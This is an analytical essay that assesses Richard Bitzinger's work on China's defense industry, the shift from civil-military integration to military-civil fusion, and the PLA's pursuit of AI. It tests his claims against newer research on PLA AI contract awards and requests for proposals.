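# Richard A. Bitzinger on China's military modernization and the PLA's pursuit of AI

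## Bitzinger's work on China and the terms it uses

Richard A. Bitzinger is a defense analyst who has written about Chinese arms since at least 1992 and about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019. He studies arms industries, military modernization and weapons proliferation, mostly in the Asia-Pacific. He spent much of his career at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and policy institute of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He was a Senior Fellow there from 2006 to 2021, according to *Richard Bitzinger*, a profile by the Organisation for Research on China and Asia (ORCA). From 2012 to 2018 he also ran the school's Military Transformations Programme, which studies how armed forces adopt new technology. He previously worked at the US Central Intelligence Agency, the RAND Corporation and two other American defense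 institutes. By August 2023 he was signing his work as an Adjunct Senior Fellow, and in mid-2026 RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page did not list him as staff.

Most of his writing on China comes back to whether the country can turn civilian technology into weapons. The main works, in order of date:

- "Arms to Go" (1992): an article in *International Security* on Chinese arms sales to the Third World.
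- "Going Places or Running in Place?" (2000): a book chapter on China's efforts to put advanced technology to military use.
- "Civil-Military Integration and Chinese Military Modernization" (2004): an article for *China Brief*, a Jamestown Foundation publication.
- "Dual-Use Technologies, Civil-Military Integration, and China's Defense Industry" (2006): a book chapter that covers the weapons factories that went over to civilian goods.
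- "Reforming China's Defense Industry: Progress in Spite of Itself?" (2007): a journal article on the reforms that began in the late 1990s.
- A 2016 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that returns to those reforms.
- *Arming Asia* (2017): a book on techno-nationalism and the arms industries of Asia.
- *Reshaping the Chinese Military* (2019), edited with James Char: a volume on the roles and missions of China's forces under Xi Jinping.
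- *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2019), with Michael Raska: an article published around a defense technology summit in Singapore.
- *Strategic Contours of China's Arms Transfers* (2020), with Raska: on China's change from arms importer to arms exporter.
- *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), with Yoram Evron and Zi Yang: a roundtable of separately signed essays. Bitzinger's own essay runs from the early 1980s to Xi.
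- *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA* (2022): a commentary, his alone, on AI and future war in general.
- *Chinese and Russian Military Modernization and the 4IR* (2022), with Raska: a book chapter on the two countries' use of new technology.
- *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), edited with Raska: a country-by-country volume. Qi Haotian wrote the chapter on China.
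- Bitzinger and Evron (2023): a book on how the United States, China, India and Israel draw on civilian technology for military ends.
- *China's "One-and-Done" Arms Buyers* (2023): a commentary on why so few countries buy Chinese weapons twice.

The commentary on arms buyers, dated 22 August 2023, appears to be his latest statement on China. RSIS's list of the programme's publications runs to mid-2025 and has nothing by him from after 2023. The lack of later work matters most for his views on AI, because his plainest forecast on the subject is in his 2022 commentary, which the journal accepted that September, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

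Bitzinger thinks China's leaders are determined to use commercial technology, above all AI, to build a military that can compete with that of the United States, and that setbacks are unlikely to make them give up. In his view, China's attempts to draw on civilian industry between the early 1980s and 2017 were mostly disappointing, though shipbuilding and electronics did better than the rest. He sees "no certainty" that Xi's more ambitious version will do better. He thinks AI may eventually change warfare a great deal, but he expects the effects to take decades.

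### The terms

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy, the air force and the missile force, and answers to the Communist Party. Much of what it wants from civilian industry is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. One of Bitzinger's examples is the radar imager developed for commercial observation satellites, which can be used to map farmland or find ships.

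Spin-on moves civilian technology into weapons. Bitzinger's example is the microelectronics industry that grew up in the 1960s, whose integrated circuits and microprocessors later went into military products. Spin-off is the reverse, as when China's missile makers began selling satellite launches.

Spin-on appeals to any defense ministry because it can save money, shorten development and lower the risk that a project fails. It also gives the military access to fields such as computing and communications, where civilian firms are ahead. Bitzinger writes in his 2021 essay that China has a further reason, because Western governments ban arms sales to it and technology from its own firms makes it less dependent on foreign suppliers. Dual-use goods that China still has to buy abroad are also much harder for those governments to control than weapons, since the sales look like ordinary commerce.

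Civil-military integration (CMI) is the usual name for China's efforts of this kind before about 2017. The term itself is not Chinese. Bitzinger takes his account of it partly from a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In CMI a country combines its defense and civilian industries so that the same technologies, manufacturing processes, staff and factories can serve both. This can happen at three levels:

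- Facility: one plant makes civilian and military goods and shares people, equipment and materials between them.
- Firm: a company keeps separate production lines but uses the same management, labor and equipment for both.
- Sector: a whole industry, such as aerospace or shipbuilding, draws on a common pool of research, technologies and production processes.

Bitzinger reports a growing belief that integration at the sector level brings the most benefit. The levels help in interpreting his judgments on particular industries, because a shipyard that builds freighters and frigates side by side integrates civilian and military work much more closely than two aircraft companies that only belong to the same state group.

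Xi Jinping's strategy of joining civilian and military innovation is best known as military-civil fusion (MCF). Evron writes in his essay for the 2021 roundtable that the government replaced the term *junmin jiehe* (military-civil integration) with *junmin ronghe* (fusion) to stress how tightly it wanted to bind the two sides. Bitzinger explained the difference most clearly in 2022. Under civil-military integration (CMI), as he describes it, civilian firms develop a technology for their own reasons and the military adopts it afterwards. Under MCF, the two sides work together from the earliest stage of research and put what they learn into a common "technology well". Either side can draw from it, so some results return to the civilian market.

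The distinction between civil-military integration (CMI) and military-civil fusion is less sharp than it sounds. Sector-level CMI already involves a common pool of research, and it is hard to see how that differs from the common well of fusion. The remaining difference is whether soldiers and civilian engineers start a project together or the military buys the product once it exists. A PLA purchase of a finished product from a private company is therefore evidence of CMI in the old sense, and evidence of fusion would have to show joint work at the research stage. Bitzinger does not use the terms consistently. In 2021 he wrote that harvesting commercial technology for its military potential was commonly called "civil-military integration", and in 2022 he called much the same thing "military-civil fusion". He also applies the newer term to American and Israeli programs, and he cites a 1997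 article for the image of the well.

The official terminology has since changed again. In *Back to the Future* (2025), Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defense economy whom Bitzinger often cites, identifies "National Strategic Integration" as the policy that now appears to guide the militarization of China's economy and bureaucracy. He describes the policy as opaque and still at an early stage.

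Bitzinger uses "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) as a collective name for AI, robotics, quantum computing, big data and connected devices. The first revolution was based on steam and iron, the second on steel, oil and electricity, and the third on the digital computer. The category is loose, and in the 2022 commentary he adds 3D printing, hypersonic weapons and even stealth, which air forces have used for decades. His argument depends on the fact that commercial firms do most of the research on the core technologies, so a military that wants them has to go outside its traditional suppliers. He puts the world's commercial research and development at about ten times the military total, but his source for that ratio dates from 2006.

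A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is an abrupt change in how wars are fought, made by new technology, new concepts and new organization together. Technology alone does not suffice, though Bitzinger regards it as perhaps the most important part. He borrows his history of the idea from Raska, his frequent co-author at RSIS, who counts five waves:

1. Soviet theorists worked out the idea in the 1980s.
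2. The US military studied and refined it in the early 1990s.
3. Later in that decade it developed a version built on information technology.
4. In the early 2000s it put that version partly into practice.
5. From the middle of the 2000s, analysts increasingly doubted the whole concept.

Raska calls AI the sixth wave and a real break from the earlier ones, and Bitzinger adopts this view. Given how the fifth wave turned out, the claim needs more than assertion to support it, and Bitzinger concedes that the past is "littered with failed predictions".

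The PLA calls the first of these changes informatized warfare, in which information networks and sensors make weapons more effective. The next stage is intelligentized warfare, in which AI and related technologies are built into command, intelligence and the weapons themselves. Bitzinger draws this contrast from the US Defense Department's 2020 report on China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a similar account but adds an earlier stage, mechanization, in which the military is supplied with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. It also notes that the phases often overlap, which helps explain why Bitzinger can call fusion critical to informatization on one page and tie it to intelligentized warfare on another. More recently, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang,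 Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligentization as a top priority for Xi.

The purpose of all this equipment is anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), which means using missiles, submarines, cyberattacks and similar tools to keep an enemy's forces out of a region or to limit what they can do there. For China, that enemy is chiefly the United States, which would have to fight a long way from home.

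### The evidence, and what Bitzinger uses

Bitzinger relies most on industrial history: what Chinese factories made, who owned the technology, which reforms the government tried and what came of them. This evidence is very valuable because it shows results, but it is dated. His 2021 essay assesses what went wrong with CMI up to 2017, but according to a footnote, that section draws on his 2004 article. The section also cites testimony given to a US commission in January 2002, so readers have to check which decade each statement describes.

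He also uses official plans, which are good evidence of Chinese leaders' aims but poor evidence of the results. He tends to quote them second-hand. For example, he takes a 2017 plan for fusion in science and technology from a working paper by Cheung, and Xi's speech to the 2017 Party Congress from an article by Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens.

Contract records are closer to PLA practice because they show what units ask for and whom they pay. CSET researchers have reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and, in a separate study, 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same years. Bitzinger uses no such records in his 2021 essay or 2022 commentary, and his publications on China seem to stop in 2023, the year both collections begin. Contract records still do not prove that a system works or that a unit has learned to use it.

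Bitzinger's forecasts are judgments. In the 2022 commentary, he writes that the effects of AI will probably take decades. He reasons from the barriers to adopting civilian technology and from the fact that many armed forces have yet to absorb the last industrial revolution, let alone the next. He doesn't use a model or give probabilities for this forecast.

Outsiders can also observe the PLA itself, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so they have to rely on encounters short of combat. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on first-hand accounts from military operators of the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Bitzinger has no comparable evidence. He comes closest in his 2023 commentary, where he collects foreign buyers' complaints about Chinese tanks,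 jets and frigates and infers from the lack of repeat customers that most Chinese arms are no more than good enough. The complaints are specific and useful, but the inference is weaker because he himself names cost and alliance politics among the reasons countries choose a supplier.

None of these kinds of evidence establishes how far the PLA has built AI into its current forces. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure this.

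None of the 49 footnotes in Bitzinger's 2021 essay cites a work in Chinese. They cite English-language scholarship, US government reports and the press, and six cite the same web article, by Toby Warden for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. This is a modest handicap for the industrial history, because scholars such as Cheung have worked through Chinese sources themselves. It is a bigger handicap on recent policy, where he relies on journalism. For example, he writes that after 2017 China encouraged companies outside the defense sector to sell directly to the military "for the first time", citing the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Evron, in the same roundtable, describes a 2005 government order that was already meant to bring civilian enterprises into military procurement, especially for spare parts and components.

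## What the record of China's defense industry shows

Bitzinger is cautious about military-civil fusion because China has a long history of defense industry reforms, most of which achieved so little that the leadership kept trying new ones. *Reforming China's Defense Industry* (Bitzinger, 2016) argued that until the late 1990s China had only limited success in building advanced conventional weapons, although it had money, foreign technology and political will.

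In his testimony to a US congressional commission, *Modernizing China's Defense Industries*, Bitzinger (2006) described the industry that the reformers had to work with. It employed some three million people in several hundred state-owned enterprises, yet in the late 1990s most Chinese-designed weapons were at least 15 to 20 years behind Western ones. Shipbuilders produced about 17 tons per worker per year, compared with about 700 in more advanced countries. Design institutes had little contact with the factories that built their weapons, neither had much contact with the PLA, and each enterprise tried to make everything itself.

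### Weapons factories turn to civilian goods

From roughly the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, the main policy was defense conversion, which meant switching arms factories to civilian products. The aims were mostly economic, namely to use spare capacity, bring in money that weapons were not earning, and get managers used to a market. In his essay for the 2021 roundtable with colleagues, Bitzinger describes ordnance factories assembling motorcycles, aircraft companies building minicars and buses, and missile plants making refrigerators, television sets and corrugated boxes. By the mid-1990s, former weapons factories produced 70% of China's taxis, about 65% of its motorcycles and 20% of its cameras. By the late 1990s, an estimated 80 to 90% of the defense industry's output, by value, was nonmilitary.

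Those numbers measure how far the factories had moved away from weapons. Making refrigerators gives a missile plant very little knowledge that would improve its missiles. Aircraft plants did acquire modern computer-controlled machine tools for airliner work, but the terms of sale ruled out military use. Shipyards could build cargo ships, but the technology this required added little to a warship. Many converted factories also lost money because they never found a dependable product or began to focus on price and quality. Bitzinger allows that conversion sometimes cut overheads and helped pay for new arms, but he concludes that more technology went from military to civilian use in these years than the other way.

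The Chinese government launched the 863 Program in the mid-1980s to fund work on aerospace, lasers, semiconductors, new materials and other advanced technologies, many with possible military uses. But it was essentially a research program and had neither the mandate nor the money to get its results into factories or weapons.

### The turn to dual-use technology

Around the mid-1990s the government shifted its focus from conversion to promoting industries that could make both civilian and military goods. The defense industry's plan for 2001–5 made spin-on an explicit goal. At the 16th Party Congress in 2002, leaders announced the principle of *yujun yumin*, or locating military potential in civilian capabilities, and later five-year defense plans gave it priority. Also in 2002, the government set up a new state group for defense electronics. Arms makers formed research partnerships with universities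 and civilian institutes, and officials pressed foreign high-tech companies to open joint research centers and hand over technology.

Funding for the 863 Program also grew, to 22 billion yuan under the 2001–5 plan, four times as much as in the whole period from 1985 to 2000. Yearly funding therefore rose roughly twelvefold, before adjusting for inflation. The plan also called for turning the program's breakthroughs into products, a goal the earlier version had lacked. The funding shows effort, but Bitzinger does not trace any particular weapon to it.

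### Why shipyards gained and aircraft plants did not

Bitzinger's best example of spin-on is shipbuilding. Chinese yards started with simple commercial vessels such as bulk carriers and container ships, then moved to more sophisticated designs from the mid-1990s. The yards dug huge new dry docks, bought heavy-lift cranes and computerized cutting and welding tools, and more than doubled their capacity. Agreements with shipbuilders in Japan, South Korea, Germany and elsewhere gave them access to advanced designs, propulsion systems and modular construction, in which workers build large sections of a ship separately and then join them.

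The navy's ships were usually built in the same yards, so naval programs could use the new docks, cranes and design software without anyone organizing a transfer between companies. China launched three destroyers and nine frigates in the 1990s. Between 2000 and early 2006, by Bitzinger's count, it began work on at least six destroyers, seven frigates and eight diesel submarines.

In his 2006 testimony, Bitzinger attributes shipbuilding's success to decisions in the early 1980s to commercialize the industry, open it to foreign technology and compete on the world market. This complicates his division of the history into two periods, because the clearest success of the second began in the first, which he otherwise treats as having achieved almost nothing. The navy waited 15 years or more to benefit, and anyone who had judged the policy in 1995 would have called it a failure. This is a reason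 to be careful with early verdicts on fusion, including unfavorable ones.

Sharing a shipyard also helps more with building hulls than with developing the engines and weapons that go into them. In 2006 Chinese surface warships still relied on Ukrainian gas turbines, French surface-to-air missiles and Italian torpedoes, and the new Song-class submarine had a German diesel engine.

Aircraft makers had foreign partners too. McDonnell Douglas set up a production line for passenger jets in Shanghai, and Boeing and Airbus arranged for Chinese factories to make parts. But different plants built the fighters, and Bitzinger saw little sign of contact between the two groups. They also had less to share than commercial and naval shipbuilders did, because a fighter and an airliner have little technology in common, while a freighter and a frigate both start as a large steel hull. Helicopters are the main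 exception. For instance, China built the French Dauphin under license, and its navy used the aircraft to hunt submarines.

The 2021 essay is inconsistent about aviation. Bitzinger lists it among the sectors where spin-on succeeded, but on the next page he finds little evidence of integration there. He supports the favorable view mostly with a forecast that the airliner projects of COMAC, the state company Beijing created in 2008, will help with the design of bombers and military transports.

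### The digital triangle, and which case AI resembles

Electronics did well without shared factories. Bitzinger takes his account from a 2009 report by James Mulvenon and Rebecca Samm Tyroler-Cooper, who described a "digital triangle" of the PLA, commercial information technology companies, and state laboratories and research funds. The PLA sponsored the work and bought commercial products off the shelf, so it benefited from companies that had to compete worldwide. Bitzinger's November 2004 China Brief article, *Civil-Military Integration and Chinese Military Modernization*, named Huawei, ZTE and the computer maker Legend among the firms that helped, and said that former PLA officers had founded some of them. The PLA ended up with its own communications network of fiber-optic cable, cellular and wireless systems, microwave relays and long-range radio. The purchase was fairly easy because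 equipment such as network switches does much the same job for military and civilian users.

AI probably resembles electronics more than ships or aircraft, because much of it is commercial software that a military can buy and adapt. The comparison works best for tasks that civilian offices also do, such as translating documents or searching large collections of images. It is weaker for AI inside a missile or a drone, which needs military data, realistic testing and a close fit with sensors and weapons. This kind of AI is closer to aircraft, whose civilian and military versions have less in common. In 2006 Bitzinger described systems integration, or getting hundreds of components to work together as one weapon, as a traditional weakness of Chinese arms makers. AI also resembles the machine tools, since it runs on advanced chips and a foreign supplier can attach conditions to selling them.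 Bitzinger does not match AI to any one of these precedents in the 2021 essay, though he does think civil-military integration holds particular promise for information technology.

### Bitzinger's explanation of the failures

Bitzinger's list of causes in the 2021 essay draws on a 2013 research brief by Brian Lafferty, Aaron Shraberg and Morgan Clemens. The institutions and rules for promoting integration were weak. Civilian companies faced high barriers to entering the defense market and guarded their intellectual property, while military secrecy made it hard for the defense side to share anything in return.

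According to his 2006 testimony, the PLA's purchasing department had not brought competitive bidding into major weapons programs. Any purchase above 2 million yuan, then less than $250,000, was exempt, so a civilian newcomer would have had few competitions to enter. In 1999 the government split each of its five big arms corporations in two, supposedly to make them compete, but then gave most of the new groups different products. In aviation, for example, one group got fighters and the other got helicopters.

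Bitzinger cites Tai Ming Cheung's 2011 estimate that less than 1% of China's commercial high-tech firms had ever done defense work. This is good evidence that integration was narrow, but weaker evidence that it was useless, because the estimate counts firms rather than what they supplied. The digital triangle worked in the same years with a few large companies, and a military that wants AI might likewise need only a few good suppliers.

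The PLA got better weapons despite weak integration. Bitzinger told the commission that most of the progress had come in spite of the recent reforms, from programs begun years or decades earlier and from heavy spending. He put the yearly procurement budget at $3.1 billion in 1997 and about $11 billion in 2006. The PLA also bought its most capable fighters, destroyers and submarines from Russia. His history is therefore a better guide to whether official schemes will bring civilian technology to the PLA than to whether the PLA will modernize.

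### How much has changed since

Much of the case for failure in the 2021 essay is old, and long passages repeat the 2004 article nearly word for word. Bitzinger put some of the old sentences into the past tense and left others in the present. He therefore wrote in 2021 that Chinese high-tech production "is still oriented" toward mature goods such as DVD players, and that China spends relatively little on high technology. In China Brief, his source for that passage was a December 2002 *Economist* article. The 2002 testimony is his source for the claim that foreign-owned companies and joint ventures accounted for 85% of China's high-tech exports.

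Some of the small edits made the claims stronger. In 2004 Bitzinger wrote that civilian and military aircraft production was "often" in separate enterprises, but the 2021 essay omits "often". In 2004 he wrote that the authorities had "yet to formulate" a specific strategy for integration. In the 2021 essay they "were unable to" do so, although the essay also describes several plans from the intervening years. The old observations may still be right for their time, but they don't support a conclusion about the whole period to 2017.

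The arms industry had changed by then. It had roughly broken even in 2002 after eight years of losses. Cheung (2019) reported in *Keeping Up with the Jundui* that the combined profits of the ten big state arms groups rose from 15 billion yuan in 2004 to 120 billion in 2015. About half of the industry's revenue and profits came from civilian business. Shipyards depended heavily on foreign technology, mostly Russian, until the mid-2000s. According to US naval intelligence, the navy's new surface ships from about 2010 were of wholly Chinese design and carried mainly Chinese weapons and sensors, though some engineering parts were still imported or made under license. This removed much of the dependence Bitzinger described in 2006. But Cheung also found that habits from the Soviet-style command economy persisted, vested interests resisted competition, and high-end manufacturing remained weak.

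Private companies have a larger role in China's defense industry than they once did, but still a subordinate one. In *Modernizing a giant*, Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2025) combined financial data on listed Chinese companies with case studies. He found that military-civil fusion had made state-owned arms firms more efficient and had gradually brought private firms into the industry. The private firms supply the big state conglomerates, which get larger subsidies and are still the only companies able to assemble advanced weapons. On this evidence, the main barrier to private firms is now at final assembly, and that barrier matters less for AI than for airframes if the PLA can buy software directly. In *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*, the CSET researchers Bresnick and McFaul (2025) go further and describe China as rapidly bringing civilian innovation into its forces.

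The best attempt to measure the flow of knowledge between civilian and defense industries is *Guns and butter*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that covers 116,097 active defense patents published worldwide between 2012 and 2022. When a defense patent cites a civilian one from the same country, the article counts this as civilian knowledge moving into defense. When a later civilian patent cites a defense one, it counts this as movement the other way. China generates these flows inefficiently, and the American defense sector is better at drawing on its country's civilian technology. These findings support Bitzinger with much newer data than his own. Patent citations are a noisy measure, as the article acknowledges, and they must miss whatever a military keeps secret or buys without a patent.

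By 2023 Bitzinger's own verdict was somewhat milder. His 2021 essay had called the earlier efforts much less successful than expected, but *MCF in China* (Evron and Bitzinger 2023) called the results of fusion so far "mixed".

Bitzinger's 2021 list of obstacles does not include corruption, which has since become a visible one. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that the arms revenues of the Chinese companies in the ranking fell by 10% in 2024, as corruption allegations led to major contracts being delayed or cancelled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles the ranking, reported a 31% fall at NORINCO, the main maker of tanks and other land systems. Deliveries of military aircraft also slowed, according to Arab News' *China's military firms struggle as corruption purge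 bites, report says* (2025). However, one year's revenue is a poor measure of military strength. The Taipei Times (2025), reporting on the same figures, noted that China had the world's largest naval and coast guard fleets and was deploying new hypersonic missiles and air and sea drones.

It is unclear whether Chinese arms makers have recovered. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) put the revenues of the world's top 100 arms makers at $766 billion in 2025, up 7.7%. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report on the figures, *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026), attributes the growth in Asia to Japanese and South Korean firms and gives no figure for Chinese ones. It also says that two American companies specializing in AI entered the ranking for the first time, with the largest revenue gains.

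## What plans and contracts show about military-civil fusion and AI

Bitzinger's belief that China is serious about military AI rests mostly on official plans. The PLA aimed to be largely mechanized by 2020, with significant progress on information networks. It aims to complete its modernization by 2035 and to become a "world-class" military by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In his essay for a roundtable with colleagues, Bitzinger calls military-civil fusion (MCF) a key component of the strategy for reaching the 2035 and 2049 goals. The goals are worded so loosely that an outsider could hardly tell whether the PLA had missed one.

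Several decisions in 2017 tied this timetable to AI. In July the government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goals were for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The plan is mostly about the civilian economy, but it also links AI to national defense. The same year, Beijing created a powerful central commission to oversee MCF and issued a special plan for MCF in science and technology. That plan listed AI among the fields for basic research.

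The doctrine of intelligentized warfare gives the PLA a use for AI. Bitzinger lists the tasks for which the PLA considers AI critical, such as command and control, intelligence processing, targeting and navigation. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, explain the theory behind such a list. PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. In "system destruction warfare" the PLA would try to paralyze an enemy by striking its communication networks, sensors and command systems. In "multi-domain precision warfare" AI would help find and hit the weak points. Informatization supplies the data, which intelligentization is meant to analyze fast enough for a commander to act on. The PLA also wants machine advice because it distrusts its own officers' decision-making. China's 2019 defense white paper put intelligent warfare only "on the horizon",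 so Bitzinger was writing about a doctrine for a future war.

### Four differences and a gamble

Bitzinger sees four ways in which MCF after 2017 differs from earlier efforts:

1. It tries to bring the whole civilian industrial base into the PLA's supply chain, with companies outside the defense sector selling directly to the military.
2. It explicitly aims to get the PLA the technologies of the fourth industrial revolution, above all AI.
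3. It redirects foreign technology to the PLA, because much of China's high-tech industry still depends on imported designs and equipment. The government encourages private firms to acquire such technology for the military.
4. It belongs to a national strategy of "guns and butter", in which military and economic strength support each other. Bitzinger thinks this may be the most important difference.

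Of the four differences from earlier programs, only the focus on AI is really new. Direct sales by civilian firms go back at least to the 2005 procurement order, and shipyards were already getting foreign technology through civilian business in the 1990s. Deng Xiaoping's slogan for the conversion years also called for "combining the military and civil". The other three differences are in scale and political backing, which still matter because earlier programs lacked both.

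Bitzinger calls MCF "a gamble". Commercial companies have the technology, but adapting it to military use will take a lot of money and effort, and legal, regulatory and cultural hurdles could slow the work. He also cites a warning by Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens that private firms lack access to large testing facilities and may end up supplying only the less sensitive components. Still, he thinks Xi, the Party and the PLA are unlikely to abandon MCF, even after setbacks.

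The four-country comparison in Evron and Bitzinger's 2023 book suggests that fusion is less a peculiarly Chinese scheme than a general problem for militaries whose best technology now comes from commercial firms. Bitzinger judged in 2021 that China's version was much more ambitious than anything the United States was attempting, though that does not mean it will produce better results. According to Chinese sources cited in Evron's roundtable essay, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016, while more than 90% of American military technology was dual-use. Because the first percentage is of companies and the second is of technology, they show only roughly how far behind Chinese officials thought they were.

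### What gets in a civilian supplier's way

Evron's essay explains why participation was so low even though the government had made it easier to find military work. A website launched in 2015 told civilian organizations what the PLA wanted and let them submit proposals, and by mid-2019 there were 32 industrial bases offering favorable terms for MCF projects. But getting a supplier's license took up to half a year, and probably much longer, and only about 2,000 civilian enterprises held one in early 2019. Many companies kept their technology to themselves because the law protected it poorly. A 2019 analysis in *Fazhi ribao*, a Chinese legal newspaper, accused the organizations involved of deliberately blocking the legislation that fusion required.

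How far a civilian firm can get into the arms industry also depends on what it makes. Evron uses a Chinese trade paper's division of arms production into materials, parts, whole systems such as engines, and the final integration of a weapon. Civilian firms work mostly on materials and parts, while the state arms groups keep the rest. He concludes that MCF has helped most with research and development, particularly by bringing in foreign know-how. This success has also led foreign governments to watch Chinese buyers more closely.

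Yang's essay, on secrecy, is more specific about the barriers to entry. A private company needs three certificates, and the secrecy certificate comes first and is the hardest to get. The company must be at least three years old, reorganize itself around a secrecy committee, and have no direct foreign investment. Its directors and senior managers may not have foreign spouses or foreign residency. At universities, people who leave the most sensitive posts face at least three years of strict controls on foreign travel and contacts. These rules suit an alloy maker better than an AI company, which may have foreign investors and staff who trained abroad. Yang also reports that the PLA and state arms makers have demanded the secrecy certificate from private bidders even for unclassified products.

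Both essays are more pessimistic than Bitzinger's about the near term, and they rely much more on Chinese-language sources. But the obstacles they describe apply to companies that want to become suppliers. These obstacles matter less if the PLA can get what it needs without contracting with the company that made it, as is sometimes possible with AI.

### The label disappears

Bitzinger published his forecast that Beijing would stick with MCF in January 2021, when the term was already falling out of official use. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism grew. Its successor, national strategic integration, is meant to join the civilian, military and national security sectors in one system. Xi first used the phrase in 2017, but Cheung found that leading state media and the defense ministry's website mentioned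 it fewer than 20 times a year, on average, up to 2021. He found 127 mentions in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi promoted the idea to military delegates that March.

Cheung calls the new policy "bigger, bolder, and broader" than MCF. It extends to strategic reserves and wartime mobilization. The MCF commission oversees it, and Cheung's diagram of the policy still includes MCF as one component.

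This confirms Bitzinger's forecast in substance, because Beijing kept the goal and the commission and gave up only the name. But the forecast was fairly safe, and the argument behind it has held up less well. Bitzinger, following Toby Warden, argued that scaling back MCF would badly damage Xi's authority. Xi let the name of a signature strategy disappear without any obvious damage, so his prestige evidently did not depend on the program's public profile. The change is also not evidence of whether Beijing would persist after a failure, since by Cheung's account Beijing was responding to bad publicity abroad.

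Cheung expects few if any official documents on the new policy. Researchers who use Bitzinger's method of reading plans will have fewer and fewer to work from, which makes procurement records more valuable.

### Who wins the contracts

The best public test of whether civilian firms now sell AI to the PLA comes from CSET. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They counted 1,560 winning organizations and sorted the 338 that had won at least two contracts by what each disclosed about its ownership.

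| Type of supplier | Organizations | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

A nontraditional vendor here is a company that does not report being state-owned. These companies, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, won the most contracts, 92 including those of its affiliates. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state group created in 2002, won 90 through its many subsidiaries. The leading nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

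Direct sales by civilian firms, the first item on Bitzinger's list, are therefore common in AI, though mostly small. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether MCF is the reason, and China's civilian technology industry was growing fast in the same years anyway.

"Nontraditional" also covers some companies with close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues call it one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Evron found that stage of production closed to civilian firms. But Tengden's founder was a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute who had helped design fighters, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. Tengden looks more like a defense engineer's startup with public investment than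 an example of spin-on from commercial technology.

The sample omits classified contracts, which probably go mainly to state groups, so it may exaggerate the share of newcomers. It may also understate that share, because the researchers did not classify organizations that won only one contract, and many of those may be small private firms. The notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. But the number of notices grew by about a fifth, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

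Most of these purchases are civil-military integration in the older sense. University contracts come closer to fusion. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. In such research, the PLA is involved while the technology is still being developed. But the contract notices do not record whether military and civilian researchers worked together.

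### What the PLA asks for

Probasco and colleagues studied what the PLA wants to buy, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political unrest, tools to detect American ships and submarines, and programs that make or detect deepfakes.

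Most of the budgets were small, and many deadlines were short, often three to six months. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is buying prototypes to find out what works, without expecting much of any single one. This differs from the usual picture of a slow defense bureaucracy and suggests that the PLA may learn faster with AI than it did with aircraft. Yet many requests exclude companies less than three years old. This rule, which is similar to the age requirement Yang describes, keeps out some of the newest AI firms.

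Many of the 9,000 requests could be for fairly ordinary equipment, because the researchers' definition of "AI-related" includes data collection and hardware that may incorporate AI. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so others cannot easily check the study's interpretations.

A tender is evidence that someone in the PLA wanted something and had a budget for it. An award adds a supplier and usually a price. Neither covers delivery, testing or training, and Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to workable systems that the PLA adopted. The records refute the idea that intelligentization is only rhetoric. But they end before a product reaches the troops, so they are still consistent with Bitzinger's view, in the 2021 essay, that turning commercial technology into military strength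 will take years and perhaps decades.

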